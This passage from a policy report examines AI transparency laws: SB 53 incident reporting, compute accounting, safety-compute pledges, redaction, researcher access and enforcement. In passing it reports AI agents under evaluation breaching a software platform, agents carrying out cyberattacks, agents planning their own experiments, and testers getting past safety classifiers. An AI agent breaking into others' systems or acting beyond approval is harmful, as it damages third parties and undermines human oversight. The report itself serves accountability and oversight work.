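Anonymous totals protect identities in large groups, but with five companies that protection can fail. If OES described an incident as "a breach of a software platform by agents under evaluation, in July", anyone who reads the news would know which company it meant. If four developers announced that they had reported nothing, they would expose the fifth. A developer that had filed all three of the first year's reports would know that its rivals had filed none.

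Statistical offices often deal with this by hiding any figure below a minimum, such as five. If OES sorted the nine incidents by type and applied that rule, the table could show a figure for at most one type, because two types would need at least ten incidents between them.

Even when anonymity holds, it can mislead. Suppose one of the five developers was responsible for eight of the nine incidents. The average of 1.8 incidents per developer would be far too low for that developer and too high for the other four. Those four, with one incident among them, would share the blame, and a bank choosing between the five could not tell which one to avoid. The developer with eight incidents would also feel less pressure to improve.

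### Whether secrecy brings in more reports

The best argument for keeping incident reports confidential is that companies will say more if the public can't read them. A candid report might show what failed, when engineers knew, and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The legal risk is real. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

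The usual evidence for reporting safety incidents comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person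 reported it within ten days, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

This is good evidence that confidentiality can help, but differences between California's system and NASA's weaken the comparison. Pilots report voluntarily and have to be persuaded to do so, whereas AI developers must report by law, so confidentiality can affect only how frankly they write and how they treat borderline cases. Removing names from a pilot's report also usually hides who wrote it, because hundreds of thousands of people could have.

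NASA also publishes many of the reports, in the pilots' own words, in a public, searchable database. Airlines can use it to learn from each other's near misses, but nobody can use it to work out how often a mistake happens, because pilots choose what to report. SB 53 keeps both the names and the accounts of what happened secret, so a developer can't learn from its rivals' mistakes unless the rivals choose to publish them.

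Secrecy in aviation applies to near misses, but when an airliner crashes in the United States, public investigators normally publish a report that names the airline and the aircraft. Other countries publish such reports less reliably. According to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), national agencies have published too few accident reports to generate recommendations that could make flying safer.

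Experience so far gives little reason to let AI developers decide whether to disclose incidents. According to CalMatters, only three of 13 companies that Stanford researchers had studied were regularly reporting incidents before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed accounts under their own names, so being publicly identified doesn't always deter a company from disclosing. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack on it, and Google commented only when a newspaper contacted it.

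California could divide incidents as aviation does. If an agent harmed someone or entered another organisation's system, the state would publish the developer's name, the model and a description of the incident, with a short delay if details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. Developers would report near misses that stayed inside the company to a body that can't punish them, and the public would get a description without the developer's name. GovAI suggests testing a "safe harbour", a limited protection from legal consequences, for developers that report early and candidly. This would make most sense for near misses. Extending it to break-ins could reduce the chance of compensation for victims, who did not choose to take part in the test.

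## Reporting computing power

A count of agent-hours covers only one use of a developer's chips. Developers also use them to train new models, run experiments and serve customers. Computing power, or compute, provides a single measure for all this work, and developers already track it because it is one of their largest costs.

If developers regularly published figures on their computing power, the public could see how fast the developers are expanding, how much capacity a few companies control, and roughly how much electricity they use. The figures could also show how much compute goes to research that AI systems carry out themselves. If that research speeds up the development of new models, legislators may have less time to react than they expect, and the first signs will appear inside the companies.

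Laws mostly use compute to decide which models they cover. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this is because training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission also calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly describes thresholds as "imperfect but necessary tools", and recommends that policymakers be ready to change both the measure and the threshold value.

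### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

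Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure was the same, although the company may well have calculated it in the same way.

The formula requires both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The Commission's examples include a model with 600 million parameters that took more compute to train (1.3 × 10^23 operations) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10^22), because its developer trained it on 11 times as many tokens.

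It also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, and many recent models don't. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the 37 billion figure correctly gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Someone who used the total by mistake would get 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A form should therefore ask for both the total number of parameters and the number used for each token.

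The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer actually achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so it is usually well below 100 per cent. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. At 35 per cent utilisation, the total is:

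100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

An outsider might learn the number of chips from a press release, but would usually have to guess the utilisation. At 25 per cent the total would be 1.9 × 10^26, and at 45 per cent it would be 3.5 × 10^26. Both totals are above California's threshold, so the guess wouldn't affect whether the law applied, but it would matter a great deal to someone comparing this developer with a rival.

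When a developer publishes the inputs to both methods, readers can check one against the other. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, at 38 to 43 per cent utilisation. Those figures give 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations, which is 10 to 24 per cent more than the first method gives. The chip-hours may include restarts and later training, which the first method leaves out. A gap of this size is not a concern, but a threefold gap would suggest that one of the inputs was wrong.

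### What the EU counts

The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, a developer should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission then lists several exceptions:

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including data that the developer throws away |
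| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating training data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the model, or attacking it to find its faults | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Training a "parent" model from which this one learns (distillation) | No |
| Training a helper model, such as one that grades answers | No |
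| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computing power used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best 10. Otherwise, developers could easily underreport by counting only the samples they kept.

The exception for distillation leaves a larger gap, because a model's official total omits the computing power used to train the model it learned from. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 500 billion parameters. Generating 1 trillion tokens with that model takes about 10^24 operations. Training a small model, with 30 billion parameters, on those tokens and 4 trillion others takes another 9 × 10^23. The small model's official total is 1.9 × 10^24, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. Training the larger model, from which the small one may have learned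 much of what it can do, took about 30 times as much.

Most of the exceptions make sense for classifying a single model. Researchers may use what they learn from a failed experiment in ten later models, and nobody could divide the experiment's compute fairly among them. But because of the exceptions, the official totals can't show how much compute a company uses to develop AI.

The figure may also be off by up to 30 per cent. A developer that reports 2.7 × 10^26 may have used between 1.9 and 3.5 × 10^26, the same range as in the example with uncertain utilisation. If two developers' figures could each be off by the full 30 per cent, readers can be sure which model took more compute only when one figure is at least about 1.9 times the other. The Commission nevertheless asks for two significant figures, so 2.7 and 3.1 × 10^26 would look different even though the two models might have taken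 the same amount of compute.

The 30 per cent margin is reasonable for a forecast, because developers have to estimate the total before the first large training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep checking it afterwards. Published figures should be labelled as forecasts or final totals, and final totals should have a narrower margin.

### Who sees the European figure

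When a developer notifies the Commission that a model will pass 10^25 operations, it has to include its estimate and the method behind it. The Commission doesn't have to publish either.

*Article 52* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have published an official list by early December 2026. Researchers have had to work out for themselves which models belong on it. In August, AI Accountability Lab judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol to carry systemic risk based on their size and abilities.

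If the list gave only names, readers still couldn't tell why a model was missing from it. The model could be below the threshold, its developer could have failed to notify the Commission, or the Commission could have accepted the developer's argument that the model is not among the most advanced. The list should record accepted arguments, with the date and the reason.

No American state makes the number public either, even though California and New York use it to decide which developers they cover.

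The Commission also depends largely on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute.

### America's short-lived reporting rules

For a little over a year, American developers had to report more about compute to their government than European law now requires. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, imposed the reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. Companies developing, or planning to develop, models with more than 10^26 training operations had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their models' weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23.

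The order also covered computing clusters, which are large groups of connected chips in one data centre. Anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example above is that size, and would pass 10^26 operations in about 33 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Reporting clusters has an advantage over reporting models, because a cluster exists before anyone has decided which model to train on it, and it must be reported even if the developer uses it for experiments.

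In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to turn these duties into a permanent system of quarterly reports. Companies would have reported covered training runs and clusters, including those they planned for the next six months, and then answered the bureau's questions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

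The public would have learned little from the system, because the reports were for officials. The system does show that a government can ask for compute figures every quarter. If Congress revives the idea, it can start from the existing draft but will need to add a public version of the reports.

### Why a model's total says so little

If a developer discloses only that training a model took more than 10^26 operations, readers can't tell whether it took slightly more or a hundred times as much. The exact total would be better, but it can also mislead.

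Each new number in OpenAI's GPT series used to mean about 100 times as much training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations if the pattern had continued. But *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-5 was nevertheless better at many useful tasks, including coding.

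Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data, and post-training then improves it for particular kinds of work. Developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then, around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train models to reason through problems, which made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods gives the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million without them.

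Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, but someone who followed only the totals for finished models would have thought that OpenAI was slowing down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A $200 million training run would be 4 per cent of the 2024 figure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also draws on media reports that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or customers.

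These are rough estimates. The spending figures depend on projections that the news site The Information obtained, and Epoch AI had to make assumptions about how OpenAI accounts for its chips. The training costs are even less certain. The article uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but a footnote suggests that training the model cost only slightly less than training xAI's Grok 4, at about $500 million. The conclusion that GPT-5 took less compute may well be right, but outsiders' estimates of the amounts could be off by a factor of two or more.

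Outsiders used to have more information about training compute. In 2020 OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3, which was 3.14 × 10^23 operations. In 2023 it withheld the figure for GPT-4, along with the model's size, and cited competition and safety. Researchers estimated the GPT-4 figure at about 2 × 10^25 operations, partly from leaks. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI compares costs but gives no total in operations, and it predicts that GPT-6 will take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but no law requires it to publish the training compute, which would show whether the prediction was right.

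### A statement of what the compute is for

A more useful report would cover the whole company and show how it divides its compute among different kinds of work. Every six months, each large developer could report its total capacity and the share that went to each of five uses:

| Use | What it includes | Rule for a borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Large first training runs | A run that the developer abandons still counts here |
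| Later training | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating private training data | Generated data counts here even if the developer later uses it for pre-training |
| Experiments | Small trial runs, tests of new methods and safety tests | An experiment that an AI agent starts counts here |
| Internal use | Staff and AI agents using the company's models | An agent's work in planning an experiment counts here |
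| Customer use | Answers and services for people outside the company | Free use counts as well as paid use |

Idle chips would count towards the use the developer last assigned them to. Google and Meta would also have to leave out the chips they use for advertising and recommendations.

Two further lines, which would overlap with the five uses, would give the share of computing power used for safety research and the share used for experiments that AI agents planned, whether or not a person approved them. If approved experiments didn't count, a developer could reduce the second share to zero by having an employee click "approve" each time.

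The unit of measurement affects the shares. Suppose a developer gives half its chips to training and half to customers. If the training chips run at 35 per cent utilisation and the customers' chips at 10 per cent, training accounts for 78 per cent of the operations performed. The equal split of chips is a better guide to the developer's priorities. The statement should therefore measure capacity, meaning the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. It should also fix one level of numerical precision, because many chips perform about twice as many operations when they use less precise numbers.

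The invented statement below covers one developer in 2027. The numbers in brackets are amounts of capacity, in units of 10^27 operations.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 4 | 10 |
| Pre-training | 20% (0.8) | 8% (0.8) |
| Later training | 10% (0.4) | 12% (1.2) |
| Experiments | 30% (1.2) | 30% (3.0) |
| Internal use | 5% (0.2) | 20% (2.0) |
| Customer use | 35% (1.4) | 30% (3.0) |
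| *Also counted above: experiments planned by AI agents* | 3% (0.12) | 12% (1.2) |
| *Also counted above: safety research* | 6% (0.24) | 4% (0.4) |

Internal use and the experiments that agents planned have both grown tenfold, while pre-training compute hasn't changed. Someone watching only pre-training compute might conclude that little was happening. A legislator worried about AI-run research would want to know about this growth, but no document the state laws now require would include it.

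The example also shows why the statement has to include the total. Safety research's share of computing power fell from 6 to 4 per cent, but the amount it used rose by two-thirds. A critic and the company could therefore give opposite accounts, both accurate. Readers need both the share and the total to see that safety research grew, but more slowly than the company's total capacity.

Statements from several developers would show roughly how concentrated computing power is. If five companies reported capacities of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 units, the largest two would have 64 per cent of the total. Developers rent many of their chips, so the rules should assign each chip to the company that uses it. Otherwise a cloud company and its customer might both report it. The total would still cover only companies that have to file, so if big Chinese companies were missing, shares based on it would overstate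 the largest developers' share of the world's compute.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20%.

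Outsiders couldn't check this, because OpenAI had not published its total compute or the team's share. They couldn't even be sure how much it had promised. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in the first year and three times as much each year after that. The promise could then mean very different amounts over the four years:

| Possible meaning of "20%" | Compute for safety over four years |
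|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's supply, spread over four years | 20 units |
| A fifth of the original machines, every year | 80 units |
| A fifth of all the company's compute, every year | 800 units |

OpenAI's wording rules out the third meaning, since "to date" excludes later purchases, but many readers probably took it that way. In the fourth year of this example, the company would have 2,700 units, and under the second meaning safety research would get 20 of them, or less than 1 per cent.

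A regular compute statement would have settled most of this within six months. Readers could have used its safety line and total to see what share of computing power the company was giving to safety research, and compared that share with the promise. A company making such a promise would also have a standard way to word it, such as "at least 10 per cent of total capacity in every statement until 2030".

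Companies could still abuse the definition of safety research. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but also easier to sell. A strict rule would count only work whose main purpose is to find or reduce serious dangers. Companies would argue about which work qualifies, so the form should require them to list their five largest safety projects and the compute for each. Readers could then see whether most of the total came from ordinary product work.

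### From chips to electricity

A rough estimate of electricity use needs only a few more numbers. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, they would use about 302 million kilowatt-hours. If cooling and other overheads add a fifth, the total is about 363 million, or roughly what 35,000 American homes use in a year.

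The EU already collects electricity figures from data centres. Its 2023 directive on energy efficiency covers those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for only about 360 such chips. Under a regulation that the Commission adopted in 2024, operators report their energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and several other measures to a European database each year.

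The regulation keeps each data centre's figures confidential. The public gets totals and averages for each country and the EU as a whole. People living near a planned data centre therefore can't use the database to see how much water a similar one uses. The figures also don't show which AI developer used a data centre or how much of its electricity went to AI, and they don't cover models trained outside Europe.

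The published average for power usage effectiveness needs particular care. This measure is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a value of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent. If a company replaces ten old buildings at 1.5 with a hundred new ones of the same size at 1.2, its average improves while its electricity use rises eightfold.

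Adding a line for electricity to the compute statement would avoid some of these problems. The line would give each developer's total electricity use across all the data centres it uses, in any country, without revealing the figures for any one site. People living near a particular data centre would still need local figures.

### Trade secrets and rivalry

Developers would probably object most to publishing the split between pre-training and later training, and their objection would have some merit. In late 2024, a rival that saw a developer shifting compute to later training would have learned something valuable about how to build better models for less money. A sudden rise in pre-training compute could also reveal that a new model was on the way.

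The public doesn't need that detail, so the agency could receive all five shares and publish a single figure for training. In the invented statement, training's share would fall from 30 to 20 per cent while the amount rose from 1.2 to 2.0 units, and readers could still see the growth in internal use and AI-run research. Publishing each statement six months late would protect most plans for new models, though a longer delay would make the figures much less useful to legislators.

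Keeping the total secret is harder to justify. Chip suppliers and cloud companies already know much of it, and developers often announce the size of a new cluster to impress investors. Publishing a rounded total would probably do little harm to a company that has already announced a cluster of 100,000 chips.

Publishing totals could also encourage a race. A developer's managers may ask for more money to catch up if they see that a rival has twice their capacity, and newspapers may treat the largest total as a sign of success. But rivals already watch each other's spending closely, so a delayed and rounded figure would probably add little to this risk. The agency could reduce the risk by listing developers alphabetically and putting the uses of compute before the total.

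Rounding protects secrets only if it is coarse, but coarse rounding can hide the trends that readers want to see. Suppose the agency rounded the total in the invented statement to one significant figure and the shares to the nearest 5 per cent. Internal use would appear as 5 per cent of 4 units in the first period and 20 per cent of 10 units in the second. After allowing for the rounding, readers could still be sure that it had grown almost fivefold, and it might have grown much more. Safety research would appear as 5 per cent in both periods, which would hide its fall from 6 to 4 per cent. The agency should therefore round the safety share to the nearest 1 per cent, which would reveal almost nothing about how the developer builds its models.

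## Withholding secrets and checking what is filed

When an agency publishes a rounded compute figure, or a system card has a redacted paragraph, readers have to trust someone who has seen the original. The more a law lets developers withhold, the more it needs independent reviewers who can see what was withheld and report whether the published part is accurate.

### What SB 53 lets developers redact

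A developer may redact its framework or transparency report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. California law doesn't require developers to send that text to OES, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for reviewing redactions. The attorney general could probably obtain the unredacted text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

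A redaction notice should describe what was withheld and why, identify who has read it, and give a date for reviewing the decision. For example, a developer could write, "Two sentences on how our software recognises a stolen password. Withheld for cybersecurity. Evaluator B has read them. We will review this redaction on 1 September 2027." This is more useful than "Redacted: trade secret". The notice should appear where the missing text was, so that readers can tell which claim it affects. The review date matters because many secrets need protection only for a time, such as the details of a security flaw that has not yet been repaired.

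One court has found an AI company's claims of secrecy too vague. xAI argued that AB 2013, California's law on training data, would take its trade secrets without compensation. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on abstractions and hypotheticals, and had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that its methods of cleaning them were distinctive. An agency could require similar detail before accepting a redaction, by having the developer explain in confidence what its rivals don't already know and how they would use it.

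### Details that help attackers or rivals

A detail is worth withholding if publishing it would let an attacker or a rival do something they otherwise couldn't. By that test, most of the fields proposed earlier for safety reports are safe to publish.

| Subject | Usually safe to publish | Often worth withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers against weapons misuse | What they should block, and how often testers got past them | The wording that got past them |
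| Biological tests | The number of attempts, the score and the threshold | The questions, and any dangerous answers |
| Security of the weights | Who tested it, and when | The layout of the network, and unrepaired flaws |
| Training | Total compute, rounded | Recent changes in method |
| Internal models | How their abilities compare with those of public models | Plans for release |

The first row will cause the most argument. A developer whose classifier misses 2 requests in 100 may say that publishing the figure encourages attackers. It might encourage them slightly, but anyone with an account can test the classifier and find that it sometimes fails. The figure is much more useful to a customer than to an attacker, because a customer can't run thousands of attacks before signing a contract. Publishing the figure may also embarrass the developer, but embarrassment is not a ground for redaction.

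### Four levels of access

Some of what the public can't safely see would still be useful to a researcher, and an auditor needs to see nearly everything. Instead of choosing between publishing a document and hiding it, a law can give different people different amounts. For the invented test of whether Model A would help a novice make a biological weapon, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What they see | Conditions |
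|---|---|---|
| Public | The result, threshold, number of attempts, safeguards and names of evaluators | None |
| Vetted researcher | The score for each attempt, and the model's answers with dangerous steps removed | An approved study, a secure computer system and a duty to publish the findings |
| Auditor | Complete transcripts and logs, and interviews with staff | No financial interest in the developer, and a public statement |
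| Agency | Anything the auditor saw, and the auditor's own notes | Named officials who need it for their work |

Europe has tried the second level with social media. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The simpler one covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers must be vetted to use the other, which covers internal data and might include how a recommendation system ranked posts.

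To be vetted, a researcher applies to a national regulator and shows that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed her funding and can keep the data secure. She must also need the data to study a systemic risk, and promise to publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator makes the decision.

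That last rule would be valuable for AI. A developer that withheld test transcripts because they contained dangerous answers would have to offer an alternative, such as edited transcripts or a supervised visit.

The results so far are mixed. The vetted route opened only on 29 October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules, and an application followed by a study can easily take more than a year. Most of the early evidence therefore comes from the simpler route, and the platforms resisted even that. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing such access. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. An American state that copied Article 40 should expect similar resistance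 and would need deadlines and fines from the start.

### How far a state can compel a company to speak

American states face a limit that the EU doesn't. The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, and courts apply one of three tests to a law that compels disclosure:

- Strict scrutiny, the hardest to pass, requires a compelling purpose and a law narrowly tailored to it.
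- Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, requires a law that directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a case on lawyers' advertising, is the most lenient. It covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about what a company sells, and mainly asks whether the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

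The test a court chooses often decides the case. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and three other kinds of content. A district court applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), treating the reports as non-commercial speech and finding that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. According to the opinion, a company's view on whether posts about election fraud are misinformation, for example, doesn't become commercial speech when the company writes it into a policy (quoted at length in Goldman, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). California settled with X in February 2025 and gave up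 those provisions.

The same court's 9 November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosures matters for AI. The state can make companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy because those are facts relevant to commercial transactions, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). It probably can't make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish their views of how climate change threatens their business. One of the three judges would have blocked the emissions reports entirely, and the losing parties can still seek further review.

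| California law | What companies must disclose | Test applied | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 587 | How they define hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Strict | Abandoned by the state |
| SB 253 | Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | Intermediate | In force |
| SB 253 | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
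| SB 261 | Financial risks from climate change | Strict | Probably unconstitutional |
| AB 2013 | A summary of training data | Intermediate | In force; xAI's appeal undecided |

xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the first of these about AI. In March 2026 a district judge refused to suspend the law. He found that it probably regulates commercial speech, since it helps people choose between AI models, but he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the First Amendment. He wanted more evidence on whether the law demands more than it needs to. xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their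 training data?*.

A developer could use these rulings against SB 53. Training compute, the number of attempts in a test and the names of evaluators are facts about the developer's own product, much like a company's figures for its own emissions. A summary of catastrophic risk is closer to the climate-risk reports, because it involves prediction and judgement. California could answer that SB 53 only requires developers to summarise assessments they have already made, but the same argument failed for AB 587. A better answer is that the law aims to prevent mass deaths, which is about as compelling an interest as a state can have, and that whether a model can help make a weapon is a less political question than what counts as hate speech. The outcome is hard to predict, and the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

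This is another reason to prefer fixed, factual fields. The free-text question suggested earlier, on why a result might be wrong, would be among the easiest parts of the form to challenge in court. The legislature should make it severable, so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest of the form in force.

If courts strike down a disclosure law, journalists can sometimes find the information in other ways, but slowly. IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'* describes a brief in the xAI case from the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation. After a 2018 ruling against California's disclosure rules for pregnancy centres, one of the organisation's reporters spent more than a year tracing contracts and tax records to show how such centres operated in Florida.

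### The enforcement gap

Even if a disclosure law is constitutional, companies can still make false disclosures or fail to make them. Shen and colleagues illustrate this "enforcement gap" with American food labels, which people often hold up as a model for AI. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which jointly oversee labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

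Private lawsuits have not filled the gap. Consumers can't sue under the federal labelling laws, though competitors can sue each other for misleading claims. Shen and colleagues cite the juice company POM Wonderful's case against Coca-Cola as a success. The Supreme Court did allow POM to sue, but a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

AB 2013 has the same weakness. The attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may help their authors sue it for far more, so, as Shen and colleagues point out, breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper than complying.

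New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows how hard it can be even to tell who has broken a law. Since July 2023 employers who use certain automated tools to choose candidates have had to get an independent audit for bias each year and post a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Employers have to publish the ratios but don't have to reach any particular value.

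In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the documents. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about the tool. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was exempt or had broken the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

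The city could have asked, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

SB 53 could also lead to null compliance, since outsiders can't see whether a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. California could prevent this by requiring any developer near the threshold to file a one-line statement that a model is not covered and why. The state could then prosecute a developer for a specific false statement.

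### False statements, fines and whistleblowers

SB 53 does provide for enforcement. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The exemption makes sense for forecasts, which can turn out wrong, but it makes a vague statement safer for the company than a precise one.

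Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, whereas AB 587 set its penalty per violation per day. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. SB 53's penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must not lie about catastrophic risk but faces no fine under the penalty section if it does.

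Outsiders can rarely prove that a statement about an internal model is false, so the attorney general will often depend on employees. The act prohibits a developer from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who made the report each month and share the reports with directors every quarter. In court, the employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even if she hadn't made the report.

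These protections are strong but cover few people. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An older state law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency, but it may not help an engineer on the sales team who learns of a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 probably doesn't cover her either. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. An outside evaluator's staff are probably not covered, even though they may be the only people outside the company who have seen the evidence. Extending the definition to every employee and contractor, including evaluators, would make false filings riskier at almost no cost to the state.

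### Who should do the checking

Governments and companies have proposed several ways to have someone check the filings routinely.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Two California bills from the 2025–26 session dealt with who would do such work. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct and rules on conflicts of interest.

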